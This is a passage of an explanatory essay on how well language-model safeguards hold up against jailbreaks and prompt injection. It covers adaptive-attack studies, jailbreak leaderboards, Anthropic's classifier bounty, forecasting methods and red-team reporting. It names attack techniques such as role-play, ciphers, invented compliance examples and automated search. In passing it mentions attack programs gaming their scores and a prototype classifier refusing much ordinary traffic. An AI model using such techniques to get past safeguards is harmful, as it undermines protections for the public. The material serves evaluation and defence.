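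Simpler attacks worked on most models of that period. In 2024 the UK's AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, found that every model it tested was still highly vulnerable to basic jailbreaks, as Cybersecurity Dive reported.

### Twelve defences and attacks made to fit them

Many researchers published defences in response, but usually tested them against a fixed list of old attacks or a general-purpose attack program not adapted to the defence. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 of these defences against attackers who adapted to each one. The team included people from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

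Some of the defences were meant to stop jailbreaks, and others to stop prompt injections, in which someone hides instructions in a document or message so that an AI agent reading it does something its user never asked for. The defences worked by adding wording to the prompt, training the model on known attacks, filtering text through a separate detector, or running a check that the attacker was not supposed to know about.

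The automated attacks repeated a cycle of proposing an attack, scoring the response and revising the promising attempts. In one version, a language model did the revising. In another, the team also trained the attacking model, rewarding it for higher scores. A third version, which the team applied to only one defence, used the target model's internal calculations. More than 500 people also attacked some of the systems in a competition with $20,000 in prizes.

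Seven of the defences can be compared on the same model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, carrying out simulated office and travel tasks. The fixed attack in the table is a standard injection supplied with the tasks, and the adapted attack is the search in which a language model revised the attack.

| Defence | How it works | Success of fixed attack | Success of adapted attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | | 30% | 100% |
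| Spotlighting | Marks the text that the model should trust | 28% | 99% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | 21% | 95% |
| PromptGuard | Separate detector | 26% | 94% |
| Model Armor | Google's commercial detector | 28% | 90% |
| Protect AI | Separate detector | 15% | 90% |
| MELON | Runs the agent twice and compares its actions | 0% | 89% |
| PIGuard | Separate detector | 0% | 71% |

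The other five defences did no better. Adapted attacks raised the success rate against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to ignore injections, from a reported 2 per cent to 96 per cent. They beat Circuit Breakers and StruQ every time and RPO 98 per cent of the time. Data Sentinel's designers had reported that it missed almost no attacks, but the attackers got past it in every case and made the model do a different task about as well as if there had been no defence.

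On Gemini, PromptGuard and Model Armor hardly reduced the success of even the fixed attack, so their failure against a better one is unsurprising. The results for MELON and PIGuard are more informative because both defences stopped the fixed attack completely.

GPT-5 Mini did the same with no added defence. The fixed attack never worked on it, but the adapted attack worked 75 per cent of the time. After no successes in the test set's 80 tasks, a statistician could be 95 per cent confident that the fixed attack's true success rate was below about 4 per cent. That estimate was probably correct, but it was no guide to how often the adapted attack would work.

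Knowing how a defence works helps an attacker, but an attack can succeed without that knowledge. Against MELON on another model, Llama 3.3, the search succeeded 76 per cent of the time without it and 95 per cent with it.

Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave their attackers a lot of computing power, on the principle that a defence should not depend on the attacker lacking it. Most of the successful attacks used little, which weakens the objection that the test was unrealistic. When the search beat a defended Gemini model, it typically needed between 14 and 46 queries. A better objection is that the attackers could see how confident the detectors were, which an outsider might not be able to do. The attacking programs also learned to get high scores without really succeeding, so the team checked the successful attacks by hand.

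They left out one family of defences, in which the agent settles its plan before it reads any untrusted text, so hidden instructions can't add steps. Against these defences, the attack would have been bound to fail in most of the chosen tasks. The design protects the agent without needing to recognise an attack, much as Firefox's unchangeable prototypes stopped a whole route of escape. However, such an agent can do fewer kinds of task, because it can't change its plan in response to what it reads.

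### Where the search levelled off

The search could make up to 800 queries for each task, but it usually stopped improving after 100 to 200. It broke 69 per cent of the 29 combinations of task, model and defence that people also attacked, leaving nine unbroken. Human attackers together broke all 29, so anyone relying on the search alone might have wrongly called those nine secure.

The comparison favours the humans, because up to several hundred people attempted each combination and the search ran only once on each. Nasr and colleagues expected that several independent runs would have found more. Only three people attempted all 29 combinations. The best of them succeeded in 75 per cent and the other two did worse than the search, so much of the human advantage came from the number of people trying, as it had with the students who tested jEdit.

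Nasr and colleagues also report that competitors beat all 40 of the competition's challenges, but in their detailed tables the share of successful submissions rounds to 0.0 per cent for a few pairings, including GPT-5 with Protect AI's detector. Either successes there were extremely rare, or they count only under the looser standard used for the headline figures, which required the agent to carry out the attacker's task but not the user's.

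The attack on Data Sentinel showed a different pattern. The attacking model's early attempts all scored badly. Partway through training it found a few that partly worked, and it quickly refined them into one that beat the defence. A tester who stopped during the early attempts would have reported that Data Sentinel resisted the attack.

### The same mistake with images

The same thing had already happened with image classifiers. Small, often imperceptible changes to a picture can make a classifier mislabel it, and researchers had published many defences. In 2018 Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine recent defences and broke six completely and one partly. In 2020 Florian Tramèr, Carlini and two colleagues broke 13 more. The second result is more worrying because the designers of those 13 had tried adaptive attacks on their own defences, but not well enough. Carlini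 and Tramèr also worked on the 2025 experiment.

Training on a fixed set of altered images also failed to protect classifiers. Generating fresh attacks against the classifier throughout its training did help, but only against the types of attack the trainers used. According to Nasr and colleagues, this is harder with language models because automated attacks on text are slower and less reliable than those on images, and often still do worse than skilled people.

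A few changes can turn a weak test into a strong one. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) describes how Schwinn and Geisler made three changes to an attack from the original evaluation and broke both released Circuit Breakers models in every case.

### Do deployed safeguards do better?

Most of the 12 defences were research prototypes or small detectors, and Nasr and colleagues chose attacks for each one separately. A company that runs a model on its own servers can combine several safeguards, watch for suspicious customers and update its filters when someone finds a way through. Nasr and colleagues reported that their attacks also got past combinations of detectors, but they did not test anything comparable to the full protection around a leading commercial model.

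For *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), Timm, Struppek and colleagues at the research nonprofit FAR.AI collected 67 known jailbreak techniques, mostly from public sources, including role-play, disguised text and invented examples of compliance. They tested 1,000 random combinations of these, plus 500 that an experienced red-teamer put together. They called a jailbreak universal if it worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in at least one of five areas, such as biological weapons or cyberattacks. The costs below are their estimates of what an attacker would spend to find a universal jailbreak by random search. The last two come from FAR.AI's summary, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026).

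| Model, July 2026 | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random combinations | In 500 expert combinations | Estimated cost of finding one |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

The older kinds of attack, at least in fixed form, had largely stopped working against two of the four models, a change from 2024. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, Adam Gleave, who runs FAR.AI and has studied attacks on AI systems for a decade, had been fairly pessimistic about defences until recently.

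If none of 1,000 random combinations works, one can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 0.3 per cent of all such combinations do. But the techniques can be combined in more than 100 million ways, so 300,000 combinations could still work. The automated graders also missed about 24 per cent of the successful responses in a sample that people checked by hand. A jailbreak that worked on 90 per cent of requests might therefore have scored below the three-quarters threshold.

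More importantly, Timm and colleagues left out adaptive search because of its cost. They note that fixed attacks tend to plateau against the most robust models, where adaptive attacks can be particularly effective. One of the excluded methods came from the UK AI Security Institute, which announced in February 2026 that it could automatically generate universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol came out later, so the announcement doesn't show that the method would have worked against either model.

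Before FAR.AI tested Fable 5, researchers at Amazon had already used an unfamiliar attack to get past its safeguards and have it identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic released the model on 9 June 2026, and the US government restricted its export three days later, after learning of the attack. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) plays down the severity, saying that weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities and that the request was among the probably harmless tasks that the safeguards block as a precaution. Anthropic has an obvious interest in playing down the attack, though it did name the models it compared.

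It responded by training a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers, which it said blocked the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases. That figure covers one known attack, and MELON and PIGuard had also stopped the known attack in the table above. The new classifier also rejected harmless programming tasks more often, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban*.

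Protection also still varies widely between models. Late in 2026 the security company Gray Swan tested models against inputs containing instructions meant to change their behaviour. The attacks succeeded 2.3 per cent of the time on Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3 per cent of the time on Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, according to Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*. Google's figure can't be compared with Gemini 3.1 Pro's much worse results in July because the two tests are too different.

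Developers of the best-protected models now mainly claim that jailbreaks are hard to find and limited in what they unlock. Anthropic considers it "probably impossible" to make any model fully robust, and said in June that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5. Government testers' results fit this more modest claim. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* described a fortyfold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart, but the institute had found vulnerabilities in every system it tested.

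## What do red-team findings over time show about one language model?

A month without new jailbreaks shows little unless the developer also reports how hard the red team tried. Anthropic recorded both effort and findings in two tests of its constitutional classifiers, which screen requests and answers for dangerous content, and published the results in early 2025. It trains the classifiers on examples that another model writes from a list of permitted and forbidden topics, called the constitution.

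### Two tests of one kind of safeguard

The first test was a two-month bounty programme, which Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) describe in *Constitutional Classifiers*. Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet protected by prototype classifiers. Participants had to find one approach that got the model to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. An answer counted if it had at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. The top prize was $15,000.

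The second test was a week-long public demonstration in February 2025, with eight questions about chemical weapons. The results come from Anthropic's blog post *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which has the same title as the paper.

| | Bounty programme | Public demonstration |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People taking part | 183 active | 339 |
| Estimated hours | 4,720 | 3,700 |
| Questions | 10 | 8 |
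| People who got answers to every question | None with a single report | 4 |
| Universal jailbreaks | 0 | 1 |

The four successful entries in the demonstration varied in quality. According to HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*, one used a universal jailbreak, one used a borderline-universal one, and two used several separate jailbreaks.

Chance could explain much of the difference between the two results. If people need 3,700 hours on average to find a universal jailbreak, a group that works for 4,720 hours still has about a 28 per cent chance of finding none. The systems were probably different too, because Anthropic had reworked the prototype after the bounty. The prototype had refused about 44 per cent of ordinary traffic, far too much for a commercial product.

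The number of hours is uncertain. Sharma and colleagues counted the blocks of time in which each participant used the system, then adjusted the total using a survey of hours worked. Their 90 per cent interval is 3,242 to 7,417 hours, and they warned that participants' own reports may have made the estimate too high.

A total also doesn't show when the successes came. Nobody got past all eight questions in the first five days of the demonstration, and then four people did on the last two days. If success had been equally likely on each of the seven days, the chance of all four falling in the last two would have been less than 1 per cent. The participants were probably learning, with help from an automatic grader that told them when an answer was good enough. Anthropic had also announced cash prizes on the third day, which may have attracted better attackers or persuaded people to keep trying.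 If the demonstration had ended after five days, Anthropic could have reported roughly 2,600 hours without a complete success, assuming participants spent about the same total time on it each day.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a successor and reports that no attack on it got fully detailed answers to all eight test questions in over 1,700 hours of testing. This is encouraging but doesn't establish that the successor is stronger, because at the demonstration's rate of one universal jailbreak per 3,700 hours, testers would find none in 1,700 hours about 63 per cent of the time.

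### What counts as a finding

Willison was disappointed that the bounty asked for a single universal jailbreak, because one that worked on only some of the questions would still have exposed a worrying gap. Participants found many of these partial jailbreaks. Of the 113 reports they submitted, more than 30 included an answer to the easiest question, and nine included answers to more than six of the ten. Some of the best reports might have counted as universal under FAR.AI's later rule, which requires success on more than three-quarters of requests.

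Sharma and colleagues set the stricter target because someone without expertise who wanted to make a weapon would need reliable answers about many separate steps. They found that the highest-scoring reports mostly exploited the grading, either by rewording a question until it was nearly harmless or by producing very long answers that happened to mention the right details. When they required as much detail as an unprotected model gives, no report answered more than five questions. Counting partial jailbreaks would therefore have overstated the danger, although the count of universal ones left out nearly everything the participants had found.

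One report at first appeared to contain a universal jailbreak. Sharma and colleagues traced it to a programming error that let a short stretch of text through after the classifier had flagged it, so they did not count it against the classifiers. Excluding it is reasonable in a study of classifiers, but an attacker could still have used the error.

### Ten minutes and seven hours

The time an expert needs to find a jailbreak is informative even when every system can eventually be jailbroken. The UK AI Security Institute's fortyfold difference comes from two tests of safeguards against biological misuse. An expert needed ten minutes to find and apply a publicly known vulnerability on the first system, while the second took over seven hours and required a new jailbreak.

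The UK government described this as an improvement "between model generations", which sounds like two versions of one company's model. The institute named neither system and said only that they were leading systems released six months apart. It also found large differences between recent systems from different companies, so part of the gap may reflect who made each system.

Luck could also have affected the result, because each system was searched only once. If search times vary as much as the gaps between random events, a fortyfold difference is compatible with a true ratio from about 1 to 1,600. Expert search times probably vary less than that, and the need for a new jailbreak is further evidence that the second system was harder to break.

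The result also depends on what the attacker wants. Davies, who leads the institute's red team, gave attack times of five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content in *State of Jailbreaks* (2025). The institute found that a system's resistance to attack depended on how much work the developer had put into its safeguards and was only weakly related to the system's general ability.

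In 2026 the institute still needed only six hours to develop a jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request in the test, according to The Decoder. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but the institute could not verify how well the final version worked. The Indian Express's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* describes the team testing another, unnamed chatbot. When the chatbot refused plain requests, the experts used an algorithm to send it thousands of automated prompts until it complied.

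OpenAI searched harder before it released GPT-5.6 in July 2026. It reported using more than 700,000 hours of graphics-processor time, or about 80 years on one chip, on an automated search for universal jailbreaks. According to the security company Penligent, the institute still found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before the launch, some within hours. The testers had extensive "grey-box" access, meaning they knew more about the system than an ordinary user would.

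By contrast, FAR.AI tried 1,500 fixed combinations of known techniques on GPT-5.6 Sol that month and found no universal jailbreak. The two results are compatible because the institute's experts could invent attacks and had better access, and OpenAI may have fixed what they found before FAR.AI began.

### Forecasting from repeated attempts

A red team can make only a small fraction of the attempts that a released model will face, so researchers have tried to extrapolate. Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) did this in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*. They sent each of 159 harmful requests repeatedly, with random changes such as scrambled letters or odd capitals, until the model complied or they reached the limit on attempts.

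Let S(N) be the share of requests that get through within N attempts. Hughes and colleagues found that it roughly follows

−ln S(N) = aN^(−b),

where *a* and *b* are constants for each model. This is a power law, in which each tenfold increase in attempts multiplies the left-hand side by the same factor. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the measured success rates at 100 and 10,000 attempts imply a *b* of about 0.28. The other two rates below are calculated from the formula.

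| Attempts per request | Share of requests that get through | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 41% | Measured |
| 1,000 | 62% | Formula |
| 10,000 | 78% | Measured |
| 100,000 | 88% | Formula |

Hughes and colleagues tested the method by fitting the formula to the first 1,000 attempts and predicting the success rate after 10,000, or after 7,200 for requests sent as images or sound. The average error was 4.6 percentage points. But the forecasts were consistently too low, which is the more dangerous error, for models that turned out to be easy to break.

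As N grows, aN^(−b) shrinks towards zero, so S(N) approaches 100 per cent whatever the constants are. The Goel–Okumoto model estimates where discovery will level off, but this formula assumes that success never levels off below 100 per cent. Hughes and colleagues suggested that the attack might eventually work on any request, but said this needed checking with many more attempts.

Two of the curves, for Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3, did flatten, partly because testing stopped too early. The program stopped attacking a request once its automatic grader classified an answer as harmful. People later reviewed these answers and decided some were not harmful, but the attacks on those requests had already ended. Those requests counted as failed attacks even though the program had not made all the planned attempts on them.

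Later work questions the formula. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) finds that success does not follow a clean power law. It also argues that success could appear to speed up after very many attempts because the test sets contain a limited number of requests. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) points out that a large N means little unless the attempts differ. Sending the same prompt 10,000 times to a model that always gives the same answer amounts to one attempt. The paper recommends reporting how many distinct responses the attempts produced.

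### Forecasting from the most dangerous prompts

The second method estimates how bad the worst prompt will be in a much larger set than anyone has tested. A prompt that the model refuses nearly every time may still work once in 10,000 tries. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call the chance that a prompt works its elicitation probability. A tester who tries each prompt once sees only refusals, but measuring the probabilities can show how likely some of those prompts were to work.

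Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one prompt in n reaches or exceeds. Drawing on the statistics of extreme events, Jones and colleagues assumed that for large n

−ln Q(n) = Kn^(−k),

which has the same form as Hughes and colleagues' formula. They estimated K and k from the ten most dangerous prompts in a small test, then calculated Q(n) for a larger n. Suppose a test gives the first two probabilities below:

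| One prompt in | Works at least this often | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 1 try in 1,000,000 | Test |
| 1,000 | 1 try in 10,000 | Test |
| 10,000 | 1 try in 460 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 try in 60 | Forecast |

Someone who tried each of the 1,000 test prompts once would almost certainly see no harmful answer. An attacker who kept repeating the most effective of 100,000 similar prompts would get one after about 60 tries on average.

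Jones and colleagues tested this on four models. Another model wrote the prompts, 100,000 for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. To save computing, they mostly measured the probability of one particular harmful answer. From samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts, they forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72 per cent of the time, and 86 per cent of the time when they forecast from 900 prompts to 90,000.

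The average error across all settings was equivalent to a factor of about 50. The forecasts were too low 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the prompts rather than only the worst ten. A developer using this method would get a useful warning more often than not, but would need to allow a wide margin of error.

### A different way of writing prompts

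Both forecasts assume that future attempts will come from the same source as the tested ones. In Hughes and colleagues' tests on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, random changes alone needed about 6,000 attempts per request to reach a 74 per cent success rate. Adding invented examples of an assistant complying cut this to 274 attempts. A forecast fitted to the first attack could have been accurate for that attack without predicting how much faster the second would succeed.

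Jones and colleagues stated that they assume test prompts and later prompts come from the same distribution, and that their attackers do not adapt to the model's responses. Real attackers do adapt, and successful participants in Anthropic's demonstration used ciphers, role-play and harmless substitutes for dangerous words, and could revise an attack whenever the grader rejected an answer. These forecasts can describe only the kinds of attack that produced the data, as is also true of Good–Turing estimates and comparisons of overlapping finds.

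### The cost of an attack

A flat curve is still evidence about the effort an attack takes. If skilled people keep using the same methods on an unchanged system and find less and less, other people using those methods will probably have to work harder too. This can be valuable because most people who want help with a crime will not spend seven hours on a jailbreak, let alone invent a new one.

But attackers can share the work. The 339 participants in the demonstration averaged only about 11 hours each, and together they found a universal jailbreak within a week. Once someone publishes a jailbreak, other attackers can use it in minutes, as the institute's expert did with the first system. Anthropic noted that a real attack would be harder, because criminals would have no grader to confirm that an answer was right, and a company could investigate suspicious users and update its classifiers.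 Anthropic left its classifiers unchanged throughout the week.

A flat curve does not establish a limit on how many weaknesses the model has or on what a different method could find. It also may not apply to other subjects, since an attacker may need only ten minutes to get the model to comply with a request outside the best-protected area. Attackers who fail can also switch to a competitor's model.

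Retraining makes the curve even harder to interpret. When a developer retrains a model or updates a filter, the next week's attacks are on a different system, and a fix for one weakness may create another. Weaknesses are also harder to count than software faults. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) reports 448 distinct universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, but each was a combination of known techniques. Many may have exploited the same weakness, which a single repair could remove.

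### What a red-team report should disclose

Suppose a red team spends 400 hours attacking a model in weeks 1 to 3 and finds 30 jailbreaks, then spends another 400 hours in weeks 4 to 6 and finds two. The figures for each method, invented here for illustration, lead to a different conclusion from the totals, which make the model look much safer because the effort was constant.

| Method | Hours, weeks 1–3 | Jailbreaks | Hours, weeks 4–6 | Jailbreaks |
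| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Role-play | 200 | 10 | 380 | 0 |
| Ciphers | 200 | 20 | 20 | 2 |
| Total | 400 | 30 | 400 | 2 |

The team's cipher specialist left after week 3, and the others went back to role-play. Role-play does seem to be exhausted, but ciphers still produced two jailbreaks in 20 hours of work, although that is a small sample. The developer should replace the specialist before drawing any conclusion from the plateau.

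To let readers make this kind of check, a red-team report should disclose:

- The hours that people worked each week, the number of automated attempts and the computing time, with an explanation of any estimates.
- Every method the team tried, including those that failed, and whether attackers could adapt to the model's answers or see how the safeguards worked.
- Changes in personnel, such as a specialist leaving or new prizes attracting more participants.
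- The jailbreaks found by each method in each period, including partial ones, with the rules for judging success and merging duplicates.
- The dates on which the developer changed the model or its safeguards, and whether the team repeated its earlier attacks afterwards.

Parts of this are already common practice. Sharma and colleagues published their grading rule, the number of reports, and their estimated hours with an interval. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI models, disclosed that OpenAI gave it the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol, a "railfree" version and the model's raw reasoning when it measured the model's abilities. METR also disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post before publication. Readers of a red-team report need to know about any such arrangement, because it may let the developer remove unfavourable results.
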